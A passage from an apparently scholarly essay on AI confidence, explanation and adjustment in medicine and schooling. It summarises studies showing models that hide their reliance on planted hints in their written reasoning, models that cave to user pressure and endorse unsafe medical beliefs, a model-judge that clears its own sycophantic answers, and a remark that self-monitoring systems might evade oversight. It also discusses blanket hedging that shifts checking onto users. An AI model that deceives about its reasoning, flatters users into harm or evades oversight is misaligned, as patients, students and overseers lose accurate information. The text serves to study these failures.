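A model's blind spot is how much less often it corrects its own errors than users' errors. The average was 64.5 per cent across 14 open models that developers hadn't trained to reason at length. At that average, a model that corrected 80 per cent of users' errors would correct only 28.4 per cent of its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, which suggests that the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't use it. However, every answer in the test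 contained an error, so the test didn't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

Tsui's results were less encouraging for mistakes that the models had made naturally, of which they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent even when he presented them as someone else's. Inserted errors are often obvious, such as a sum that is off by one, but a model tends to accept its own errors as correct when it checks them.

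Stronger models may have this problem too. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The paper hypothesizes that strong models make fewer shallow errors, so those that remain are deeper and harder to fix. This fits the findings of *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), in which models already trained to reason gained little from extra rounds of self-correction.

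### Wise machines

A confidence score is useful only when the system has some basis for it. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) discusses problems where a system may have none, because the situation is unlike anything in its training data, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the values at stake can't be measured on one scale. The paper argues that people deal with such problems through wisdom. A wise person has strategies for the problem itself, such as rules of thumb, and metacognitive strategies for managing those.

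Johnson and colleagues give the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. Two sensible rules, "trust your own judgement" and "trust whoever knows more", conflict here. Daphne needs some way to choose between them, notice what information she lacks, and check that her conclusion isn't absurd. Johnson and colleagues argue that current AI is weak at all of this.

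They expect that improving a system's ability to monitor its own reasoning would make the system more robust in new situations, easier to understand, better at cooperating and safer. To measure progress, they suggest adapting psychology's tests of wise reasoning, in which raters judge how someone thinks through a dilemma as well as what they choose. They propose training a model first to recognise when a situation calls for, say, humility, and then to act humbly.

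Their argument is mostly an analogy with people. A system that can notice unfamiliar cases would plausibly make fewer bad mistakes in them, but it is less clear that it would also explain itself better. They admit that people may not observe their own reasoning at all and may instead make up a useful story afterwards, and a metacognitive machine might do the same. They also suggest that wiser AI may be more cooperative because wiser people are, but in people the link between wisdom and cooperation may depend on motives that a machine lacks. Liu and colleagues warn that a system better at monitoring itself might also be better at evading human oversight.

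### When the check shares the error

When a model checks its own answer, it may miss errors that come from its training. If it learned from outdated medical guidelines, it will probably use the same guidelines for the check.

One way to check a model's answer is to ask the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and treat disagreement as a sign of doubt. This can expose random guesses. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. But as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, not all wrong answers come from random guessing, and models also reproduce familiar human misconceptions. A model that has absorbed a misconception may give the same wrong answer every time, so this check could miss the error.

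Suppose a program misreads 10 scans in every 100. An independent check that catches 8 errors in 10 would leave 2. But if the check has the same weaknesses as the program, it might miss 7 of the errors entirely and catch the other 3 at the same 8-in-10 rate, which would leave between 7 and 8. That is still an improvement, and perhaps an inexpensive one. The danger is that staff will see the word "checked" and assume that only 2 are left.

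The best protection is to check the answer against evidence the program didn't use, such as a biopsy. A hospital needs such evidence anyway to find out whether the program's confidence matches its accuracy, because the program's output alone can't show that.

### When the system hedges everything

A system can also avoid mistakes by never answering, but then it is useless. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the 2025 paper, points out that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain when they are uncertain. Kalai and colleagues note in the paper itself that a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. Starke and colleagues warn that overly cautious output can also mislead when the evidence is very strong.

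Mariya also had the models give a list of possible answers instead of one, long enough to include the right answer 90 per cent of the time. The better model's lists for the English questions contained 63 per cent of the options on average, or about two and a half out of four. The weaker model's lists for the Arabic questions contained 89 per cent. These cautious lists reflected the models' uncertainty, but they left a doctor with nearly as much to work out as before.

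Blanket warnings are worse because they don't vary with the risk. If a chatbot ends every reply with advice to see a doctor, a woman asking about her medicines can't tell which replies she should worry about. The warning may protect the company from complaints while leaving the checking to her, the person least able to do it.

The abstention rule discourages a system from deferring too often because it penalizes each deferral. Developers should publish the share of questions a system answers alongside its error rate on them, so that nobody can hide a decline in one figure behind an improvement in the other. Hospitals and schools also have to provide someone with enough time to review the cases the system defers.

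## Explanation: giving reasons to the people affected

Suppose a program at a skin clinic flags a mole on a man's back as a probable melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and the man asks why. An engineer might find that the program flagged the mole because a nurse had drawn a ring of purple ink around it. A dermatologist might point out that the mole has a ragged edge and has doubled in size since the spring, which would justify removing it whatever the program had reacted to. The clinic's director might say that the clinic uses the program because it found more melanomas than the clinic's doctors did in a year-long trial.

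The man could get any one of these answers without the other two. The ink explains the program's output, but it gives him no reason to have surgery and doesn't explain why the clinic uses the program, which it may have bought only because a rival had. The ragged edge is a good reason for surgery even if nobody knows what the program reacted to or why the clinic uses it. The director can defend the program's record without being able to say anything about this particular mole.

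Theunissen and Browning think the institution's reasons are the most useful to doctors. For the network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die, a standard technical explanation would have correctly named asthma as the most predictive feature. The doctors would have been as puzzled as before, because the extra care that kept those patients alive was not recorded as one feature in the data. They needed someone to tell them that the network predicted deaths under the care patients usually received.

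Institutions often can't explain even this much. Theunissen and Browning describe a cancer patient whose doctors pressed her to have another round of chemotherapy because a program predicted it would make the cancer less likely to return. The doctors couldn't tell her how the developers had trained the program, which cancers it handled best or when anyone had last tested it. An institution's reasons also go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted a largely untested program to predict which patients would get worse. Using it was defensible when doctors knew very little, but much less so eight months later, when both the virus and the patients had changed.

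### Why institutions might owe people an explanation

One reason to want explanations, based on Buijsman's argument about reliance and correction, is that they may lead to better outcomes. Other philosophers think institutions owe people explanations even if outcomes would be the same without them.

In 2009 the city of Washington, D.C., introduced a program called IMPACT to identify poor teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs because of it and couldn't find anyone to tell them why. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses their case to introduce an argument with four premises:

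1. People have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to put their case to those who decide about them, to follow the rules and to get mistakes corrected.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest in institutions that have power over people and that people can't avoid.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than other kinds of information would.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

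Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to explanation. Someone might reject the third premise, because evidence that something went wrong can be enough to start a complaint. Her example is Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who applied for several low-skill jobs. Each employer gave him a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. But most people with the same evidence wouldn't have known that they had anything to complain about.

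Vredenburgh wants institutions to state their rules and the main reasons for them, and to tell people what they would generally have to do to get a better result. She doesn't ask for an account of the computation. For example, an Australian government program looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six. The program would calculate her income as 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and the government might demand back benefits she had rightly claimed while out of work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their debt notices were wrong without knowing anything more about how the program had handled their own cases.

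The most serious objection is about cost. An explanation has to be true and intelligible, but a simple account of a complicated program may be false, and an accurate one may make sense only to experts. Writing a personal explanation for everyone could be very expensive. Vredenburgh replies that institutions should explain their rules in general terms and provide free experts, much as welfare offices provide caseworkers. These experts could help people understand a true explanation, but if the only rule anyone can state roughly matches what the program does, they may pass on a mistake. Vredenburgh accepts that in some high-stakes cases, where an institution imposes harms or decides what people are entitled to, it may have to give up the opaque program.

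Her argument fits schools and insurers better than diagnosis. A pupil who knows the criteria for a higher set can work towards meeting them, but a patient cannot choose whether to meet the criteria for pancreatic cancer.

The same limit applies to the argument in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) that opaque programs undermine autonomy. Vaassen argues that to shape our lives according to our goals, we need to know what leads to the results we care about. If an opaque program makes a life-changing decision about us, we lose some of that knowledge and so some control over our lives. This is a good argument when people can act on the causes of the decision. If a program rejects a university applicant because of her maths grade, she can retake the exam once she knows the reason. If it rejects her because of her age, an explanation might help her complain but wouldn't help her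 get in next year.

Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, is more concerned with power. He argues that:

1. Opaque systems create new relations of power and intensify old ones.
2. Such power is generally permissible only if people exercise it legitimately and with proper authority.
3. This requires that reasonably competent members of the community can find out whether they do.

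A school board that used an opaque program to allocate places might be doing so fairly, but parents couldn't tell. Still, they may not need an explanation of every decision. Buijsman notes that an institution could publish what a system is for, how well it works and what biases it has. That would let parents object to the system as a whole, but he adds that it wouldn't help a mother who accepts the system but thinks it made a mistake about her son.

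Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, argued in a 2020 article that responsibility is a relation between the person who acts and the person affected, who can demand an answer. A doctor who can't explain what she is doing with an AI system can't give that answer, however well she controls the system. Baum, Mantel and colleagues argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that people are responsible for a decision only if they know enough about it. When a program's recommendation differs from a doctor's judgment, they think the doctor needs an explanation of the recommendation, preferably in terms of reasons, before she can be responsible for choosing between the two.

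The radiologist who deferred to a program about a tumour is a difficult case for both arguments. The program's record in past disagreements with him was a reason to follow it, and the family could dispute that reason. So he needed reasons, but they didn't all have to be about the program's inner workings. He still couldn't have told the family what was wrong with his own reading of the X-ray.

### The case against a right to explanation

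In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, because it is usually superfluous, impossible to obtain or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They admit that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) similarly argues that the moral reasons for wanting explanations call for something that automated systems can hardly provide.

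Rarity alone is a weak argument, since most people with a right of appeal never need it. But Karlan and Kugelberg are probably right that other remedies are often better. A pupil who thinks a program misjudged her essay may gain more from having another teacher read it than from a list of features that lowered her mark.

That suggestion is consistent with *What we owe to decision-subjects*, in which Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that people who make decisions about others owe them proper consideration, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates this duty. On such a view, the pupil's complaint might be that nobody had properly considered her essay, and a careful second reading could address it without any explanation of the program.

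### Reasons that a doctor can dispute

Doctors and teachers may need explanations to do their own work. In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) imagine a doctor who has chosen one treatment when a program recommends another. She can see that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this, discovers that ethnicity is linked to a genetic condition she had overlooked, and changes her mind. In another case, she might know that the link was spurious and reject the recommendation.

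If the program were more accurate than she is but opaque, she would have to choose between her own treatment, which was probably worse, and one that contradicted her judgement for no reason she could see. She would also learn nothing from the disagreement. Lim and colleagues cite a program that linked creatinine, a waste product doctors measure in blood, with how well certain cardiac arrest patients did on a form of life support. Researchers then used this link to develop a new score for deciding which patients should receive the life support.

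Lim and colleagues say that critical engagement gives hospitals a reason to prefer transparent programs, but that greater accuracy can outweigh this reason. Their conclusion is plausible, and it is modest because it doesn't claim that medicine requires transparency.

But true explanations are not always worth engaging with. In an example that Lim and colleagues take from earlier work, a program recommends palliative care for a patient called Hal partly because he likes badminton. Neither Hal nor his doctor can tell whether liking badminton indicates something important, such as fitness, or is a coincidence in the data. Lim and colleagues reply that developers should design better explanations and hospitals should train doctors to use them. That would help if the program relied on a few factors that doctors could recognise. But if its accuracy came from thousands of weak patterns, a faithful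 explanation might be useless to doctors, and simplifying it enough to be useful might make it inaccurate.

### Explanations that don't report the cause

Engineers often explain an opaque program by building a simpler one that imitates it, but the imitation may be wrong about the patient a doctor is treating. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which justify the action. They argue that effective explanations should provide motivating reasons, and that methods applied after the fact are presented as providing these but provide normative reasons at most. In the skin clinic, such a method might point to the mole's ragged edge when the program had reacted to the ink.

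Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This seems to offer something better, but the reasoning can also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't report what actually produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that the model had relied on a hint.

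Planted hints may make models look worse than they are in ordinary use. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models tended to answer yes to both, or no to both, and argued for each answer. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. This method detects only explanations that contradict each other, so it would miss a false explanation that a model gave consistently. All of these models are old by late 2026, and the figures may not hold for newer ones.

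An unfaithful explanation can be worse than none if it persuades people. Lim and colleagues imagine a doctor who hires a skilled rhetorician to justify all her decisions, including the bad ones. Her patients would learn nothing from his arguments and might reasonably trust her less. A language model that wrote a justification for every output of a diagnostic program would play the same role, and improving its arguments would make the program's mistakes harder to spot.

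Lim and colleagues concede that a model that refused to defend bad recommendations could be very valuable. They also wonder why the hospital wouldn't ask the model for the recommendation itself if it reasoned that well. One answer is that judging a proposal can be easier than coming up with one.

The rhetorician objection is strongest when the listener can't check what she hears. If a model's explanation mentions a ragged edge, the dermatologist can look at the mole, and the edge is a reason to remove it even if the program never used it. But she can't use that explanation to decide whether to trust the program about the next mole, because it leaves out the program's reliance on the ink.

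### Whether explanations improve decisions

Experiments have often found that explanations bring little or no benefit. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive-care doctors prescribe drug doses for patients described on a screen. A program's suggestions changed what the doctors prescribed, but adding a simple explanation did not increase this effect. How useful the doctors thought the explanations were also did not match how much the explanations had influenced them.

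Buijsman reports several similar results from studies that showed people which features had mattered most, or how a different input would have changed the output. In some of these studies, people who had seen the explanations were no better at predicting what the program would do next, so he thinks the explanations had failed to help them understand it, not that understanding is useless. This is a reasonable interpretation, but it makes his view hard to test, because whenever an explanation fails to improve decisions, he can say that it wasn't good enough.

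Other experiments have had better results. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked people to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. They reasoned that people accept bad advice when checking it takes more effort than it seems worth. Explanations reduced this over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. De Jong and colleagues (2025) reduced over-reliance with partial explanations, which left people to do some of the thinking themselves.

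Explanations may also protect people when a system gets worse. Buijsman describes an experiment by Spatola (2024) in which a chatbot helped people with reasoning puzzles. People who saw only its answers came to rely on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it just as much when it began making more mistakes. Those who had relied on it most did worst overall.

These successes involved puzzles, where a person can often check a solution once she sees how it works. Nobody can check in the same way whether a shadow on a scan is cancer. The experiments therefore support explanations that give a doctor something to check, such as a blood result or a visible feature of the scan, much more strongly than they support a chart of which pixels most affected the system's answer.

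### Explaining the decision instead of the program

Buijsman argues that hospitals must be able to explain their final decisions, but he doesn't think they should wait for opaque programs to become explainable. A hospital can use an opaque program if people can explain the decision without mentioning the program. He therefore advises against programs that output the decision itself, or something close to it, and leave a human to approve or overrule it.

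One of his examples is a program for sepsis. It suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the doctor's uncertainty, rather than predicting whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor orders the tests, interprets them and makes the diagnosis. If the patient's family asks why, she can point to the test results, which she knows how to read.

Another example comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial, an AI system replaced one of them. The radiologist and the system read the images independently, so the radiologist could not blindly follow the system. If either suspected cancer, the case went forward for further assessment. The system saved radiologists' time, and the screening found slightly more cancers.

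In Buijsman's last example, a health insurer's program automatically pays claims with high scores. An employee reviews the rest without AI advice and approves many of them. Anyone whose claim is rejected can talk to the employee who rejected it.

This proposal avoids much of the trouble with faithfulness, because the doctor gives her own reasons instead of guessing at the program's. It also suggests a better use of AI in grading. A program could pick out essays that deserve a second reading, without showing the teacher a mark that she might simply accept.

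Buijsman's argument works less well for omissions. Suppose the sepsis program fails to suggest a test, the doctor doesn't think of it either, and the patient dies of something the test would have found. The doctor can explain her diagnosis from the tests she ordered. But if she had come to depend on the program for ideas, an honest account of why she never ordered the missing test would have to mention the program. The argument assumes that doctors remain good at choosing tests themselves.

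The mammography example has a gap of its own. Suppose the radiologist and the system each wrongly flag 5 per cent of healthy women, and that their errors are independent. Together they will flag

1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 9.75 per cent

of healthy women. Two radiologists with the same error rates would flag just as many. But in 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75 per cent of cases, or nearly half of these false alarms, only the system will have seen anything suspicious. If one of these women asks why she needs more tests, nobody may be able to tell her what it saw. Buijsman can say that the tests will settle the diagnosis, and that a doctor can explain that. But the decision to call her back may cost her weeks of worry and perhaps a biopsy.

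The insurer also treats its customers less equally than it seems to, because people whose claims the program doesn't approve have to wait for an employee. Buijsman says that approved claims need no explanation, since nobody wants to contest one. But if the program gave low scores to one group's claims more often than to equally good claims from others, that group would wait longer for the same money. Rejection letters would not reveal this unfair delay.

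Buijsman's proposal also has a drawback when a program's diagnoses are much better than the doctor's. A hospital that used such a program only to suggest tests would sometimes miss correct diagnoses for the sake of decisions that its staff could explain. The hospital would have to decide how many missed diagnoses to accept in return for explanations, and the proposal includes no method for deciding this. The proposal is most attractive where an independent test can confirm or refute the program's diagnosis, because the patient may then get most of the program's benefit and an explanation too.

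### Legal rights to an explanation

Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), when an organisation makes an automated decision about a person, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Taylor notes that lawyers have disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to explanation.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union answered much of that question in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated check by a credit agency. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claimed that the information was a trade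 secret, it would have to show the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

The words "actually applied" seem to exclude a plausible story made up afterwards. They also make the right harder to satisfy. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) describes a persistent gap between what a right to explanation demands and what machine learning can deliver, and the ruling doesn't close it. Canadian legislators tried similar wording in Bill C-27, which would have required organisations to give "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction" (Babic and Cohen, 2024). The bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended.

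The GDPR's rule applies to decisions that organisations make solely by automated means, so it may not help a patient whose doctor has the final say. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that people make with help from AI. It gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right is closer to Buijsman's proposal than to a requirement to explain the program's calculations.

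Article 86 applies only to certain listed uses of AI, including school admissions, the assessment of what pupils have learned, the pricing of health insurance and the triage of emergency patients. Most diagnostic software isn't on that list, because the Act classes it as high-risk through the separate rules on medical devices. A pupil could use the article to ask about a final grade, but the woman with suspected pancreatic cancer probably couldn't use it to ask about her scan.

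## Adjustment: changing an answer, a recommendation or the system

Suppose the man with the mole learns that the program reacted to a nurse's ring of purple ink. Knowing this does him little good unless something changes. The nurse could wipe off the ink and take another photograph, and the program could revise its answer. If he would rather have the mole checked again in a month than removed now, the clinic could take that into account in its recommendation. The developer could retrain the program so that ink no longer affects it.

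Adjustment can mean revising an answer when someone challenges it, fitting the output to a person's values or needs, or changing the system after errors. A system can do one of these well and another badly. A chatbot may accept a correction and then make the same mistake with the next patient. A program that is retrained every month may still rank treatments in the same order for everyone.

### How much an objection should count

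A user who says "I think that's wrong" gives a system some evidence, provided that people object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose a calibrated system is 90 per cent confident in an answer, and such users object in 80 per cent of cases when the system is wrong and 30 per cent when it is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

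P(right | objection) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.35 ≈ 0.77.

Out of 100 such answers, users will object to 27 right ones and 8 wrong ones. The system should therefore reconsider, but it shouldn't change its answer merely because someone objected. If users objected to right and wrong answers at the same rate, an objection would carry no information and the system's confidence should stay at 90 per cent.

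If an error is 5 times as bad as deferring to a person, the system should answer only when it is more than 80 per cent confident. One objection that lowers its confidence to 77 per cent would then be a good reason to call in a person, though not to adopt the user's answer.

It also matters who objects. If doctors object to 80 per cent of wrong answers but only 5 per cent of right ones, a single doctor's objection should reduce the system's confidence from 90 to 36 per cent. If the same doctor repeats the objection, that adds very little evidence, since someone who objected once will probably object again whether or not she is right. The system should separately assess any new reason, such as a test result it hadn't seen.

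A chatbot talking to a stranger doesn't know these rates, so it can't do the calculation exactly. But the calculation shows why a chatbot would be wrong to ignore all objections or to accept them all. GPT-3 often gave way when users told it that 3 + 3 was 7.

### What models do when users push back

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 500 medical questions from US government health websites, each paired with a false claim that a physician had checked. In some trials, the user made the claim while asking the question. In others, the user disputed the model's answer after it had answered correctly. The study also varied the user's stated profession, whether the user cited invented sources, and whether the model's instructions contained the correct answer. Every combination was run ten times, for 1.2 million trials in total.

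Models endorsed the false claim in 2.53 per cent of trials when it came with the question. They gave up a correct answer in 6.99 per cent of trials when the claim came after they had answered, and in 6.30 per cent when their instructions also contained the correct answer. Users who said they were physicians changed the model's answer in 9.01 per cent of these disputes, medical students in 8.15 per cent, nurses in 5.77 per cent and laypeople in 5.05 per cent. Some deference to doctors would be reasonable if the model could verify who they were, but anyone can claim to be a doctor. Expertise also doesn't explain why medical students succeeded so much more often than nurses.

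Invented sources made models more likely to accept a claim that came with the question, but less likely to give way when the user disputed their answer. In the written reasoning of two models, Ping and colleagues found more assessment of the user's evidence when it came in a dispute. When the models wrote about their own earlier answer instead, they gave way more often, with the rate rising from under 2 per cent to about 77 per cent when this self-reflection took up more than 40 per cent of the sentences. This doesn't show that self-reflection causes sycophancy, since a model that is already giving way may write more about its supposed mistake.

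Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, put models under more sustained pressure. They wrote 600 conversations in which a patient starts with an unsafe belief and then sends four more messages. The patient cites their own experience, then friends and family, then articles or videos, and finally demands that the model agree. In one conversation, about taking two products that both contain acetaminophen (paracetamol), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave safe advice three times and then agreed with the patient.

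Across 20 model configurations, models agreed with the unsafe belief in 5.9 per cent of their first replies and 75.7 per cent of their last. The final message demands agreement but offers no new evidence, so it should have changed almost none of the answers. Telling models not to be sycophantic reduced the rate of agreement over all five replies from 58 to 43.9 per cent. GPT-5.4-Mini did best, but it still agreed at some point in about half of its conversations.

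These results are hard to reconcile with those of Ping and colleagues. GPT-OSS-120B gave up a correct answer in only 0.41 per cent of their disputes, but agreed with the patient at some point in 78.3 per cent of Joy and Farhan's conversations. The extra rounds of pressure can't fully explain the gap, because the models overall already agreed 58.5 per cent of the time after one round. Scoring probably matters too, because Joy and Farhan counted a reply as unsafe if it supported the belief, even if it included warnings. Ping and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as their automated judge, so it judged its own answers, although its judgements mostly matched human raters' on a sample. Joy and Farhan's results suggest that a safe first answer isn't enough, but neither figure is a good estimate of how often real patients get bad advice.

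Patients also can't always tell when their request is unreasonable. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao et al., 2025) found that models produced false medical information in response to illogical requests, even when they had the knowledge to identify the requests as illogical. A patient without that knowledge might take the reply as confirmation that the request made sense.

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors on 252 common misconceptions in six subjects, including physics and economics. After the model replied to a misconception, the student defended it with advanced jargon, cited her notes, or pleaded with the model not to tell her she was wrong. Each model gave way about 14 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 gave way more often to pleading (18.1 per cent) than to jargon (7.7 per cent), while Claude gave way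 more often to jargon (17.9 per cent) than to pleading (8.9 per cent).

The two models also served as judges. GPT-5.2 judged none of its own answers sycophantic, while Claude judged 14.1 per cent of them sycophantic. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed 530 answers on which the judges disagreed and decided that 520 were sycophantic. They also checked 98 answers that both judges had passed and found 10 of them sycophantic. If the same share of the other passed answers were sycophantic, the true rate would be about 23 per cent. Newer models may do better. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, found that prompts imitating students' messages substantially biased models' accuracy, but that more capable models tended to be less sycophantic.

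In the experiments by Ping and colleagues, Joy and Farhan, and Kasneci and Kasneci, the user was always wrong, so a model that never changed its answer could get a perfect score. A hospital choosing a chatbot would also need to know how often the chatbot accepts a correction when the user is right.

### Whose values a recommendation serves

Holm's patient Hannah might reject a recommended treatment because of her values. *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) raised the same problem with IBM's Watson for Oncology. Watson sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups and ranked them by disease-free survival, the time patients live without signs of the disease. McDougall, a bioethicist at the University of Melbourne, points out that some patients care more about avoiding side effects, for example. The ranking therefore imposed one value on all patients, and it wasn't obvious that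 the ranking depended on a value.

Suppose treatment A gives a patient a 70 per cent chance of surviving for five years and a 40 per cent chance of lasting nerve damage in her hands. Treatment B gives her a 62 per cent chance of surviving and a 5 per cent chance of nerve damage. Let w measure how bad she thinks the damage would be, where 0 means that it doesn't matter and 1 means that it is as bad as dying within five years. If these are the only things she cares about, A is better for her only if

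0.70 − 0.40w > 0.62 − 0.05w,

which means that w must be below about 0.23. A program that ranks treatments by survival has set w at 0 for everyone. A violinist might put it at 0.3, and B would then be the better treatment for her.

Ezio Di Nucci disputed McDougall's argument, and Debrabander and Mertes later returned to the debate in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (2021). One objection is that Watson only advises the doctor on what the evidence supports, so the doctor and patient can still choose an option lower on the list. McDougall anticipates this and replies that the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start, rather than being considered in response to it. Her reply is persuasive if people tend to accept whatever is ranked first. But a doctor who asked the violinist about her work before opening the list could avoid much of the problem, and a ranking by survival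 does no harm if it is clearly labeled as measuring only survival.

Another objection is that machine learning could make medicine more personal by predicting, with enough data, how a treatment would affect a particular patient. That would make the figures of 70 and 62 per cent more accurate, but it wouldn't determine w. A program might also predict which treatment violinists usually choose, but this violinist may be about to retire and choose differently.

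McDougall proposes "value-flexible" AI, which would rank treatments by each patient's own values and might prompt doctors to ask about them. She leaves open how this would work in a clinic and whether it could adjust as a patient's priorities changed during an illness. Few people could put a number on w, so it would probably be easier for the program to show how the ranking changes with it, for example by putting B first for anyone who would find nerve damage very hard to live with.

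### Telling people what they want to hear

A system that adapts to people can easily start flattering them. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, describes sycophancy as helpfulness taken to an extreme. It notes that the ability to steer a model can be useful, but can also reward agreeable answers over accurate ones.

The violinist's case suggests that a patient's values should be able to change which treatment comes first, but not the survival figures. If she says she is sure that B works just as well as A, the program should still tell her that her chance of surviving is 8 percentage points lower with B. Similarly, if a man with chest pain refuses to go to hospital, a chatbot can accept that the choice is his and tell him which symptoms should change his mind, but it shouldn't agree that the pain is harmless.

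This rule isn't quite enough, because a program could mislead with true figures by leaving others out. If the violinist hopes to hear that B is best, the program could describe the nerve damage in detail and never mention survival. It should therefore also tell her anything likely to change her choice. It also shouldn't always take her first answer as final, because someone who has just received a diagnosis may not yet know what matters most to her. McDougall draws on earlier work in bioethics which holds that doctors may need to explore patients' values with them.

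Tone is harder to separate from content. Kasneci and Kasneci consider the objection that softening a correction may be good teaching, because blunt correction can discourage students. They also accept that a tutor should often follow a teacher's conventions. For example, it should use an unusual symbol for acceleration if the student's notes do, but it should correct notes that say heavier objects always fall faster in a vacuum. Kasneci and Kasneci call a response sycophantic only if the tutor endorses or substantially blurs a misconception after the student has pressed it to agree. This definition is sensible, but the disagreement between their judges shows that it is hard to apply. Training models to be warm can also make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) that Ping and colleagues cite.

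### Contesting a diagnosis

Sometimes a patient doesn't want a different recommendation but thinks that the diagnosis itself is wrong. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that a bare right to disagree is worthless, and that patients need enough information to contest a diagnosis effectively. They list thirteen pieces of information under four headings. For the man with the mole, the headings might work like this:

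| What he may contest | A possible complaint | What he would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The photograph shows a different mole | What data about him the program used, and where it came from |
| Bias | The program learned mostly from skin lighter than his | What the training data was, who labelled it, and how anyone tested for bias |
| Performance | The program flags too many harmless moles | How accurate it is and how anyone measured this, the main indicators and alternatives, and what would lead to a new diagnosis |
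| Division of labour | The dermatologist just approved the program's answer | What the program did, what the staff did, and who is responsible |

Ploug and Holm think that clinics must always tell patients that staff used advice from an AI system. Developers and clinics must be able to supply the rest of this information, but only on request, because most patients won't want to contest anything. Ploug and Holm think that doctors' own diagnoses should be contestable too, although asking for training data would make no sense in that case.

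They also claim that contestability doesn't make a program less accurate, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the program's calculations. This is right about most of the list. A clinic can say where its data came from and who is responsible, however opaque the program is. But it may not always be able to state the main indicators, because explanations of opaque programs may not reflect how they reached their answers. Staff can partly get around this by experiment. If they photograph the mole again without the ink and the program no longer flags it, the man has grounds for his complaint.

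Patients need more than information to get a diagnosis reconsidered. Ploug and Holm mostly describe what patients may ask, and say much less about who must re-examine the case or how quickly. The clinic would also need someone with the time and authority to change the result, just as a school needs someone to hear appeals against grades.

### When the system is no longer the one that was tested

If the man wins his case, the clinic will correct his diagnosis, but the program will react to ink in the next photograph too. Someone has to change the program, but the evidence that it was safe came from tests of the old version.

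An update can improve a program on average but make it worse for some people. Suppose a program misdiagnoses 10 per cent of patients in both a group of 900 and a group of 100. After an update, it misdiagnoses 7 per cent of the larger group and 20 per cent of the smaller one. Total errors fall from 100 to 83, but the smaller group's errors double.

A program that keeps learning while people use it may go through many such changes that nobody decided on. It could also learn from its own mistakes as if they were correct answers. For example, if the radiologist who deferred to a program had recorded the tumour as benign, the program might have treated his report as confirmation. If a chatbot learned from users' approval, every user who liked being told he was right could make it slightly more sycophantic. Kasneci and Kasneci mention that OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it was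 too agreeable.

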